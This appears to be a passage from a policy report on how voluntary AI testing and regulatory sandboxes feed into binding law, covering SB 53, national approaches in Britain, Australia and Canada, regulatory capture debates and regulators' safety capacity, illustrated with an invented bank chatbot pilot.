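| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind in 2024 | A large developer must have one and follow it |
| Publish a report with each new model | Leading companies often released such reports, with varying detail | The report is compulsory and must cover certain subjects |
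| Report serious safety incidents to the state | Companies disclosed incidents when they chose to | The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers | Policies differed between companies | Employees can go to court if their employer retaliates |

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. A company might promise, for instance, to tighten its security before using a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Before California passed SB 53, the company could drop that promise whenever a competitor got ahead. A large developer in California can still change its framework, but it must publish and explain the change. Each violation of the law can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

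The evidence that voluntary practice shaped this duty is strong. In the text of SB 53, California's legislators noted that major developers had already made published frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Governments had also encouraged the practice at a May 2024 summit in Seoul, hosted by South Korea and Britain, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. In this case, a government-convened voluntary commitment did become binding, but through a state legislature rather than either host government.

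The one clear trace of federal policy in SB 53 is its threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", which appears in the same words in Biden's 2023 order. The threshold came from the order's reporting duty, not from anything federal testers found in models.

Government testing seems to have had little influence on SB 53, which does not require companies to give their models to a public tester. Large developers must report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A company might mention CAISI's work there, but it could also state that no outsider was involved. Ziosi traces the law's approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of experts wrote after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter 2024 bill that would have required yearly outside audits. The experts recommended letting companies design their own precautions, making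 them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it.

New York softened its law in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the text closer to California's. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Both governors accepted disclosure duties but rejected stronger controls.

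SB 53 could also make future federal guidance binding. California can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, even if that standard is a guidance document, as long as it is at least as strict. A company that chose to follow the document would then have to comply with it. Federal officials would still need to write such guidance. The August framework would not qualify because it covers testing before release.

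### Amodei's proposal and the new Congress

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which already takes part in voluntary testing, made the most detailed recent call for compulsory federal testing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed a law requiring frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside their companies. The law would let the government block a training run it considered too risky. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

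Outside testing and risk assessments build on existing practice, but the power to block training goes well beyond it, because every federal scheme so far has concentrated on finished or nearly finished models. The wait is also a new kind of requirement, because it applies to a company's internal use of a model, which the public would not see.

Sacks called Anthropic's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). On this view, a large company asks for costly rules because smaller rivals will struggle to meet them. The plan would also restrict Anthropic, but a rule can burden its sponsor and still hurt competitors more. Whatever its motive, Anthropic, a participant in voluntary testing, now wants the government to have powers that Trump's June order disclaimed.

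OpenAI made a more cautious case for federal law earlier in the year in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which names the White House commitments and companies' work with CAISI as existing building blocks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates the blueprint to the day after the White House's order and the same week as a draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge of frontier oversight. Nolan quotes her saying that this work should happen "where it can be seen and questioned". The bill would therefore address the August framework's secrecy as well as its lack of force.

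The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for such bills. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A committee could subpoena the unpublished framework. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in each house, so supporters would need many Republican votes.

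### Britain, Australia and Canada

The British government planned to turn voluntary testing into a legal duty. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should test their new models before release, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do so. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. After it won, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an independent public body.

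The government had not introduced that bill by the end of 2025. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay aligned with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, continued to test frontier models in 2026. Its work shows that a government can run tests for years without the legal power to require them, as long as companies keep agreeing to them.

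Australia wrote its voluntary standard and its proposed law as a pair. In September 2024 the government published ten voluntary "guardrails", including testing AI systems, keeping records and allowing human control. On the same day it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. Nine were the same as the voluntary ones. The tenth replaced consultation with the people affected with a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the requirements. Adopting the voluntary standard would therefore have helped a company prepare for the law.

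Australia proposed mandatory AI guardrails but did not enact them. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until officials had checked for gaps in existing law. In October the government replaced its ten voluntary guardrails with six shorter practices. In its National AI Plan, published in December, the government dropped the proposal for separate mandatory guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws and regulators, supported by a new AI Safety Institute.

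Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27. Chatbots spread faster than the bill progressed, so in September 2023 the government issued a voluntary code for advanced generative AI to cover the period until the law took effect. Companies such as Cohere and BlackBerry promised to assess risks, test their systems and monitor them after release. In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and cancelled unfinished bills, including C-27, leaving the code with no law to replace it. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he would not bring the bill back in the same form.

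### Why the rules did not follow

One explanation is that no regulator had the power to enforce the tests. By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore could put good practice into guidelines for banks because it already supervised them. CAISI and the British institute can examine a model but cannot license or fine its developer. Canada's bill would have created a commissioner to enforce its rules, but the bill did not pass, so the country got neither the rules nor the regulator.

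This helps explain why test results did not gradually become supervisory expectations, but not why legislators failed to create the missing powers. California had no AI regulator either, and gave the work to its emergency services office and its attorney general. The US government did have one strong power, export control, and used it within days of launching a voluntary scheme. Australia had several regulators with relevant powers, and its government cited them as a reason not to pass a new law.

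The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett offer a different account in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much to improve their conduct voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether a law is worth organising and campaigning for. Companies can forestall the law by improving just enough that the campaign is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose a strict law would bring the public benefits worth $100 million, and a campaign for it would cost $30 million. If companies volunteer measures worth $71 million, a law would add only $29 million, so nobody campaigns. If public anger cuts the cost of campaigning to $10 million, the companies must offer measures worth more than $90 million to prevent a campaign. The theory therefore predicts that voluntary measures will become stronger as the threat of a law grows. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found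 some support for this in American pollution data from 1988 to 1992. Toxic emissions fell faster in states with more members of environmental groups and in states where emissions started high.

The Joint Commitment fits the prediction about timing, since companies promised more after the hacking incidents had raised the pressure for a law. Trump's praise for "self-policing" also suggests that voluntary action gave him an argument against legislation. But he had opposed binding rules before the companies signed, so the commitment did not cause his opposition. It also did not satisfy potential campaigners for binding rules. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported on the commitment in the same newsletter as the launch of Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. In California, voluntary action helped legislation rather than forestalling it, because legislators used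 the companies' voluntary frameworks as a model for the law.

Another possibility is that tests change too quickly to put into legislation. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, gave this reason when he said, as quoted by Duball, that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House task force report, though he also called consensus "elusive". According to Ziosi, a government that acts early may lock in a bad policy, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

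Legislators can work around the speed of change, however. A statute can require a test and let an agency update its content. Trump's order does much the same on a voluntary basis, by directing officials to "develop and maintain" the benchmark and letting the NSA apply it. California named no test and instead required companies to disclose and follow their own methods. The speed of change therefore better explains why the state laws contain no pass marks than why there is no federal law.

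Political opposition is the explanation that best fits the American evidence. Federal lawmakers and those in the three states were dealing with the same companies, models and tests, but only the states passed laws. The federal duty to report test results also ended when the presidency changed hands, without any new finding about whether it worked. The comparison is imperfect, because the state laws require less than a federal testing law would, and a Democratic governor vetoed California's stricter bill.

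Outside the United States, the opposition was less partisan. The British and Australian governments backed away from their own plans while still in office. British ministers worried about relations with Washington, and Australian ministers about the cost of new rules to the economy. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, and the next government chose not to revive it.

The new Congress will help show which of the last two explanations matters more. If Democratic majorities pass a bill requiring testing and Trump vetoes it, politics will have been the main obstacle. If they have the votes and still require only disclosure, as California and New York did, the difficulty of putting tests into law will look more important than it does now.

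## Do early participants shape the rules in their own favour?

David Sacks called Anthropic's plan for frontier AI "regulatory capture". Critics could easily bring the same charge against almost any company that joins a pilot and then supports a binding rule, but proving it is much harder. Good evidence shows that companies in sandboxes differ from the rest of the market, and some rules closely match what participants were already doing. Cases in which participants deliberately pushed a rule away from the public interest are harder to find, and in Britain the sandbox may have helped participants' competitors too.

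### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers are too quick to see capture whenever an industry does well out of a regulation. They think a convincing claim needs three parts:

- a definition of the public interest that is specific enough for others to prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
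- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift

One of the most quoted pieces of evidence for regulatory capture is an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of federal railway regulation, and predicted that the regulator would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one interested observer expected to happen.

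The public interest is often the hardest part of a capture claim to define. Engstrom (2013) notes that any such claim depends on a difficult judgement about what policy would have served the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked AI policy experts in 17 interviews what regulation should achieve, and got 14 different goals. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that researchers could use statutes Congress has passed to define the public interest. This approach works less well for pilots, which often come before the statute.

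Whether Singapore's privacy law moved towards industry depends on what it is compared with. The final law lets companies count their own interests, which makes it more favourable to industry than the government's 2018 plan but close to the European Union's rule. Calling the change from the 2018 plan capture would still require evidence that companies pressed for it, and sandbox participants are not known to have done so.

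Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it completely. So even if banks influenced a chatbot rule, it does not follow that the supervisor should drop the rule or stop running pilots.

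Regulatory capture can make rules stricter or weaker. In the classic version, established companies get rules that keep newcomers out. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, companies get regulators to weaken a rule or enforce it less. Sacks's complaint about Anthropic concerned the classic version, but a pilot could also lead to corrosive capture if officials conclude from it that a product needs little regulation.

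### Money, information and shared outlook

A bank in the invented chatbot pilot could influence officials through money, information or a shared outlook. It could donate to a minister's campaign or offer an examiner a well-paid job. It could let the testers ask about fees, where its chatbot does well, but not about loans. After months of meetings with bankers, officials might also start to think of a wrong answer as a customer-service problem rather than a breach of the law.

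Pilots are most exposed to influence through information, because officials run them to get information. This influence is also harder to detect than a donation, which tends to leave a record, because outsiders rarely know which tests a company declined to run. Influence through a shared outlook is the hardest to prove. Carpenter and Moss hold it to the same standard as the other kinds, so friendly relations between officials and companies don't prove it. Proof requires evidence that companies set out to shape the officials' thinking and that the public lost as a result.

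Wei and colleagues found a similar emphasis on information when they interviewed experts in early 2024. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, as an important channel in American AI policy. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and information management in nine, but donations and gifts in only four. One expert said that companies selectively share examples of responsible use, partly to suggest that governments don't need to step in.

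Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. The sample was small and excluded anyone working for a general-purpose AI developer, so it may have leaned towards people who worry about those companies. That makes the finding more striking, although the US had few AI rules to capture at the time.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are less cautious in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they analysed news articles about major AI events and identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture". News reports are a good way to find out what companies try, but they don't reliably show whether a particular rule would have been different if the companies hadn't tried.

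### From volunteers to a biased rule

The case against pilots doesn't need bribery or even bad faith. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The companies that volunteer are not typical of the market.
2. Regulators depend on those companies for information.
3. The rules therefore fit what the volunteers already do.
4. Other companies, or the public, bear the cost.

#### Are volunteers typical?

Participants in the British sandbox tended to be larger than other young financial technology companies and to raise money more often. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, matched participants from the first five cohorts with other start-ups of the same age and industry. The participants had about 22 employees on average, compared with 11 in the matched companies, and raised money in 17% of the quarters studied, compared with 13%.

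These figures measure size and funding, not product safety. Participants' products could be safer or riskier than others. A company that invites outsiders to test its chatbot probably expects a decent result. But the FCA prefers sandbox products that fit existing rules poorly, and some of those may be riskier than what is already on the market.

The best evidence on unrepresentative trials comes from China, where ministries in Beijing often try a policy in a few places before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) examines four decades of these trials. A 2021 version of the paper counts 633 of them and finds that more than 80% took place in areas that were economically better off than those left out. Politicians' incentives, such as local leaders' hopes of promotion, could explain nearly half of this bias.

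Local governments also tried harder during a trial, spending almost 5% more on the policy area concerned, and the extra spending did not recur when the policy went national. A company in a pilot has a similar reason to assign its best engineers to the product and move them elsewhere afterwards. The comparison isn't exact, because Beijing usually chose the trial sites itself. But the Chinese trials suggest that officials can get an unrepresentative sample even when they don't rely on volunteers.

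Unrepresentative volunteers can badly mislead a regulator. Suppose a financial supervisor runs a chatbot pilot, and the banks that volunteer handle 20% of all customers' questions. Their chatbots give false answers to 2% of questions, compared with 10% at the other banks. The pilot would find an error rate of 2%, but the rate across the market is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.4%.

| | Volunteers | Other banks | Whole market |
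|---|---|---|---|
| Share of customers' questions | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Rate of false answers | 2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| False answers per million questions in the market | 4,000 | 80,000 | 84,000 |

A supervisor that took the pilot's 2% as typical would expect 20,000 false answers per million questions instead of 84,000. It might decide that the problem is too small to need a rule, in which case its mistake would harm customers. Or it might set a limit of 3%, believing that nearly every bank already meets it. The volunteers would then not have to change anything, while the other banks would have to cut their error rate by 70% on average or withdraw their chatbots.

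The 3% limit might still be good for customers, but it could be too lenient if every bank could reach 1% at a reasonable cost. The volunteers have a reason to prefer 3%, because a limit just above their own results burdens their competitors without requiring them to change anything. The supervisor could set too lenient a limit without any lobbying, which would not be capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. It would be capture if the volunteers knew that 1% was better for the public and successfully pressed for 3%.

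Extra effort during the pilot would make the estimate only slightly worse here, because most of the error comes from leaving out the other banks. If the volunteers' rate rose to 4% once testing ended, the market rate would be 8.8%.

#### Do regulators depend on participants?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, who in AI are often large technology companies with a stake in the outcome. The dependence is greatest when officials cannot check what participants tell them. In Singapore's AI assurance scheme, for example, officials see test results only if a participant agrees.

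Regulators with stronger powers can get information from sources other than volunteers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore drew on its own review of banks for its AI guidelines, and Singapore's privacy officials used enforcement cases and foreign laws. These regulators depended less on volunteers than the argument implies. A new AI agency without the power to demand documents would have to rely more on what volunteers provide.

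Officials may also fail to correct for a bias they could have noticed. In the Chinese trials, some local governments received unexpected income from land sales during a trial. The extra money had nothing to do with whether the policy was good, but the policies tried in those places were more likely to become national. Wang and Yang also found that, after a national rollout, places resembling the trial sites benefited more. Of these studies' findings, this comes closest to showing that a biased trial led to a biased policy, though the participants were local governments and the bias favoured similar places rather than an industry.

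#### Do the rules fit what participants already do?

Some early participants clearly do. Dubai's regulator wrote rules for automated investment advice after studying one company's operating model, and California's law on frontier AI requires safety frameworks of the kind leading developers already published. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies might want such rules because they can avoid spending more on compliance while forcing competitors to operate at the same level.

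A law may closely match the leading companies' practice because that practice is good and legislators sensibly copied it. To distinguish this from company influence, a researcher would need to know which options officials considered and rejected, and who argued against them. In California, a stronger alternative did exist, because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. But he might have preferred the weaker approach for reasons unrelated to company pressure.

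Companies may have more influence when a standards committee settles the details. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the European standards for the AI Act and does not publish its members' affiliations. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to identify the members from their online profiles, mainly on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they were involved.

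| Affiliation | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Campaigners found that companies and consultancies made up 55% of the committee members they could identify. They could count only people who mention the committee online, and employees and consultants may do so more often because it helps their careers. The European Commission has since cited a questionnaire launched in March 2025, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The questionnaire came from the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, whose supporters may have been keener to reply. Some people whom the campaigners counted as consultants might also have described themselves as independent.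 The two figures are therefore compatible, but neither comes from a full count of the members.

Head counts may not show how a company exerts influence. A company with branches in several countries can join each country's standards body, and so have several people at the same European meeting. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries make similar points, then realised that they all had the same manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting, said that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and set the starting point for everyone else. A company that leaves a pilot with a tested method could do the same.

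There is also evidence that industry doesn't always get its way. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones. But the European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement on quality management, because the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their scope and level of detail. The Commission can also refuse to give a finished standard legal effect.

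Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so the outcome doesn't settle whether companies dominate the committee.

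#### Who gains and who pays?

Participants in the British sandbox seem to have raised more money as a result. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that entering the sandbox increased the capital a company raised by 15% and made the company 50% more likely to raise any. An earlier version of the paper, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), puts the average increase at about $700,000.

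Companies entered the sandbox in five cohorts between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers compared those already in it with those that would enter later. They also compared participants with outside companies of similar age, industry and location, whose chief executives were of the same sex. Both comparisons gave nearly the same result. But the FCA didn't choose participants at random, so a difference that investors could see but the researchers couldn't might explain part of the gain.

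Hellmann and colleagues found no such gain. In their data, participants were already more successful at raising money before they entered, and did not improve significantly afterwards. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ partly because the studies handled company characteristics differently. Their funding analysis also had only 38 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

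The more surprising result concerns companies that stayed out of the sandbox. Two or three quarters after a company entered, more high-growth start-ups appeared in the same industry, and after a year more companies raised money. The result for new start-ups is fairly strong, but the one for funding is weaker because it reached statistical significance in only one of the nine quarters examined. Even so, if the sandbox protected its participants from competition, one would expect the opposite effect.

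Hellmann and colleagues suggest that competitors can copy what a participant has worked out with the regulator. Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, for example, agreed with the FCA that investors could qualify by completing short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone starting a rival platform then knew that the FCA would probably accept the same method. This helps competition, but if the quizzes were too easy, every platform that used them could expose customers to the same risk.

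The experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues were also more worried about harm to the public than to competitors. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for "regulatory moats against competition" in recent decades.

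If that is right, critics of AI pilots should look harder for duties that regulators dropped, delayed or never proposed. One change to examine is the extra year Singapore gave financial firms to put AI controls in place, although firms outside the industry consortium benefited as much as its members. Researchers know little about any harm to the public. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to assess the sandbox's effects on consumers or financial stability, and the published version of their paper adds results on companies' survival and patents instead.

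### Two interests visible in Singapore

In 2017, Lee & Lee saw a head start for participants in Singapore's data-protection sandbox. That benefit is real, but it comes from timing and doesn't require participants to change the content of the rule. Competitors could read the same proposals and comment until 21 September 2017, and they could use the new grounds for handling data once the law took effect.

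A company that spent two years building data-sharing partnerships under an exemption might keep that head start even after other companies were free to compete for the same partners. But no company is known to have received an exemption, so the promised advantage may have been small in practice.

AI testing companies openly asked for measures that would help their own business. Miguel Fernandes of Resaro, a testing firm in Singapore's 2025 pilot, told the AI Verify Foundation that accreditation could help ensure consistency. Resaro and AIDX, which had called for common standards, were later among the first five firms the government accredited.

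The firms had a motive, acted on it and got what they wanted, which meets one part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The test also requires a loss to the public, which is missing here. A hospital that buys a test of its chatbot usually can't judge the quality of the work, so it may want accreditation as much as the testers do. The scheme is also free and voluntary, so it is a weak barrier to competitors.

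Testers and buyers could benefit from different criteria. The scheme considers a firm's track record, and firms that took part in the pilot already have one. If assessors turned away a capable newcomer for lack of experience, buyers would have less choice and the established firms would face less competition. Evidence of capture would be a list of such rejections and proof that accredited firms had asked for the criterion that caused them.

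The testing firms wanted different things. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained that testing was costly and complex for those without large budgets, and participants asked for wider access to the technology. Cheaper tools would help small developers but might reduce the fees some testers could charge.

### The best case on each side

Hilary Allen, an American law professor, is one of the best-known critics of financial sandboxes. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019) and later work, she warned that they can put innovation ahead of consumer protection and financial stability, and that countries competing to attract companies may offer ever looser terms. Her concern applies even when no company misleads anyone, because an agency that has publicly invited start-ups to innovate wants them to succeed and may find it hard to conclude that a product should not exist.

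In a related criticism, *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* (Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska, 2022) uses the word "riskwashing" for the way a regulator's involvement can make a financial product look less risky than it is. On this view, a participant can gain from the regulator's reputation even if no rule changes.

Cornelli and colleagues provide some support for this, although they see the effect as a benefit. They describe acceptance into the sandbox as a "stamp of approval" that investors take as a sign of a company's quality. The increase in funding was largest in the first two quarters after entry and had faded by the fourth. Since a test lasts about six months, much of the money arrived before the company had submitted its final report. Investors were responding to the FCA's decision to admit the company, before they could know how the test had gone.

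Investors may still have been right. The FCA screens applicants, and Hellmann and colleagues found that it admits companies that do better than similar ones outside. But a company can be a good investment and still sell a product that harms customers. Riskwashing would be a more serious problem if customers also treated admission as a safety certificate, but neither study tested whether they do.

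Defenders of sandboxes can cite the same data. Cornelli and colleagues found larger gains for small and young companies, and smaller gains for companies whose chief executive had a background in financial law. Large banks can afford lawyers who know what the regulator wants, so a sandbox may reduce an advantage that established companies already had.

CIPL, a data policy think tank supported by companies, argues more broadly in *Learning from Practice* (2025) that officials who work with a new product learn things that help them write better guidance. It concedes that others may see sandboxes as giving a select group special privileges. Defenders can reply that companies would still seek influence without sandboxes, but in private meetings that leave no test plan or report behind. That reply is persuasive only if outsiders can read a sandbox's test plan or report.

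The defence is strongest for schemes that help a newcomer understand an existing law, since the regulator isn't choosing a rule for everyone else. The critics have a better case when a regulator bases a general limit on a few participants' results, especially if those results stay secret.

### What could reduce the bias

**Open consultation.** A consultation lets companies that stayed out of a pilot object to a rule before it is final. This clearly changed Singapore's privacy law. In Europe, anyone with an interest in a draft AI standard can comment during a "public enquiry" without belonging to a national standards body, and the committee will have strict time limits for dealing with the comments, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation.

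But consultation can bring in more of the same kinds of participants. Jason and Susan Yackee found in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) that American agencies changed their rules more in response to comments from business than to those from others. In the chatbot example, customers who received false answers may not know it, so they are unlikely to write in. Consultation would probably do more to protect the 80% of the market that stayed out of the pilot than the public.

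CIPL recommends that regulators publish exit reports or summaries but protect commercially sensitive information. Those aims conflict when the most useful finding is an embarrassing failure. One compromise is to name the participants, describe the tests and give the range of results without saying which participant got which result. A consumer group could then see that the supervisor's 2% figure came from banks with only a fifth of the market.

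Regulators could also say which rule changes came from which tests. Publishing the employers of standards committee members, and the clients of those who are consultants, would cost little and would settle most of the argument over who sits on JTC 21. In their code of conduct, CEN and CENELEC currently tell participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when using information from meetings.

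Some regulators also advise innovators outside their sandboxes. The British Information Commissioner's Office, for example, answers any innovator's new questions about data protection within 15 working days. This reduces the advantage of participating in a sandbox, but it doesn't correct any bias in the evidence the sandbox produces.

**Recruiting non-volunteers** directly addresses the error in the chatbot example. Suppose the market has 100 banks of equal size, of which 20 volunteered, and the supervisor randomly selects 10 of the other 80 for the same test. If those 10 average 10% false answers, the supervisor can weight the two groups by market share and get 8.4%. An unweighted average of all 30 banks would be too low, at 4.7%.

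Ten banks are a small sample but could be enough to show that the pilot was misleading. If their error rates typically differed from the average by about four percentage points, the 95% range for the market rate would run from roughly 6% to 11%, still far above 2%.

Getting reluctant companies to take part is difficult. A financial supervisor can usually require them to. An agency without that power could pay companies to participate, or test publicly available chatbots as an ordinary customer would. Testing from outside wouldn't cover a system that only a bank's staff can use, or explain why a chatbot failed, but it would give officials at least one figure they could obtain without a company's consent.

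**Civil-society seats.** The EU funds some civil-society representation in standard-setting. The European Commission says it grants an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. These grants cover all their work on standards, not only AI. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. ECOS mostly follows the AI work from a distance.

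A fourth organisation, Small Business Standards, leads the working group on risk and quality management. It can speak for companies too small to send their own experts, but it represents businesses. A committee could therefore become more balanced between large and small companies without giving the public much more say.

The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process, the cost and a lack of specialist skills still hold these groups back. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) found that most experts consulted saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. A company can send several engineers to a meeting, while a charity may have one person covering every working group.

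The institute also doubted that technical standards would settle the legal and political questions that the AI Act leaves open, such as how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. More seats on standards committees would not solve that problem. A consumer representative could help a committee define what counts as a false answer, but a legislature or public regulator should decide whether it is acceptable for 2% of customers to still be misled about their loans.

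## Do these pilots make AI safer or regulators more capable?

Even a rule that treats every company fairly may prevent little harm if no one notices when a product breaks it. Voluntary pilots could help in two ways, either of which can happen without the other. A company that finds a fault during a test may fix it, which makes that product safer. Officials who take part may get better at finding faults in other products.

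### Five parts of safety capacity

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells some customers that they can repay a mortgage early for free, when the bank charges a fee. To get this fixed, a supervisor needs staff who can design a test, methods that catch the error, access to the chatbot, evidence of what it told customers, and the power to make the bank act. Strength in one of these doesn't make up for the lack of another. Even skilled staff can't find the error without access to the chatbot, and if they find it but have no power over the bank, they can only ask for a fix.

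Organisers often report how many companies joined a pilot, but that number reveals little about any of the five parts. These would be better signs of progress:

| Part | Sign that a pilot improved it |
|---|---|
| Staff | The regulator can run a similar test a year later without the pilot's outside experts |
| Methods | Two teams that test the same system get similar results, and both find faults that someone planted in it |
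| Access | Testers can examine systems they couldn't examine before, including those of reluctant companies |
| Evidence | Officials hold comparable results from many systems, including the failures |
| Power to act | Companies fix faults they would otherwise have left, or the regulator can stop those that refuse |

It also matters who gains the capacity. If six banks hire the same firm to test their chatbots, the firm gets six rounds of practice, while each bank learns about its own chatbot. The supervisor may learn only what the banks and the firm choose to report.

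### Singapore, Europe and the United States

| | Singapore's AI assurance schemes | EU AI sandboxes | US frontier testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Most practice goes to testing firms | Depends on the country; engineers are scarce | Specialists, but without stable leadership |
| Methods | Clear gains | Few shared tests so far | Some gains, partly secret |
| Access | As much as the company allows | Good, for volunteers | Very good, for volunteers |
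| Evidence | Methods public, results private | Reports to the authority, often unpublished | Officials see results, the public sees few |
| Power to act | None from the schemes | Strong | None from the testing agreements |

In Singapore, testing firms probably gained the most. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation leave all the testing to these outside firms, which work on their own computers or the client's. They got real products to practise on and introductions to possible customers. Companies learned how to test their applications. IMDA's officials learned enough to write the Starter Kit, a clear gain in methods, although the kit's mistaken rule about sample sizes shows that the methods still need checking. But officials who only advise on tests get less practice than those who run them. Singapore's government has developed skill in running tests mainly in its AI Safety Institute, which tests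 models itself.

The EU's sandboxes have the strongest powers of the three, because the authority can suspend a test and, in many cases, enforce the AI Act afterwards. Their weakness is staffing. Ahern notes that national authorities have to encourage innovation, explain the Act, supervise companies and enforce the law against them. They need lawyers to advise on whether hiring software counts as high-risk, and technical staff to measure its accuracy. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that research centres, certifiers and private firms could supply the experts, but an authority that contracts out every test may lose the expertise when the contract ends.

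The EU has some testers of its own. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the AI Office was one of three members that ran tests of AI agents' hacking skills in that exercise. This work concerns general-purpose models, so it gives little direct help to a national authority assessing a small company's hiring software.

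American officials have had unusually good access, including to unreleased models with weakened safeguards, and developers got expert testing in return. The federal testing centre also turned some of its experience into methods others can use. NIST (2026) reported in February that the centre had released draft practices for automated benchmark tests and asked for public comments. The loss of senior staff since then puts the centre's testing capacity at risk, because it still needs people who can recognise when a written method fails.

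### What a regulator learns without the results

Participants in Singapore's scheme can keep their results from officials, but they publish their methods, thresholds and difficulties. From these, a regulator learns which risks worry companies, which tests are practical and how much work the tests take, and it can use this information to write a guide.

A regulator that doesn't see test results doesn't learn how often products fail. If the six banks in the invented pilot had kept their results private, the supervisor might know that each bank asked its chatbot 400 questions and aimed for no more than 5% false answers. But it wouldn't know that two chatbots missed that target or that one gave false answers to 10% of questions, so it couldn't tell whether 5% was too easy or which questions to ask other banks about.

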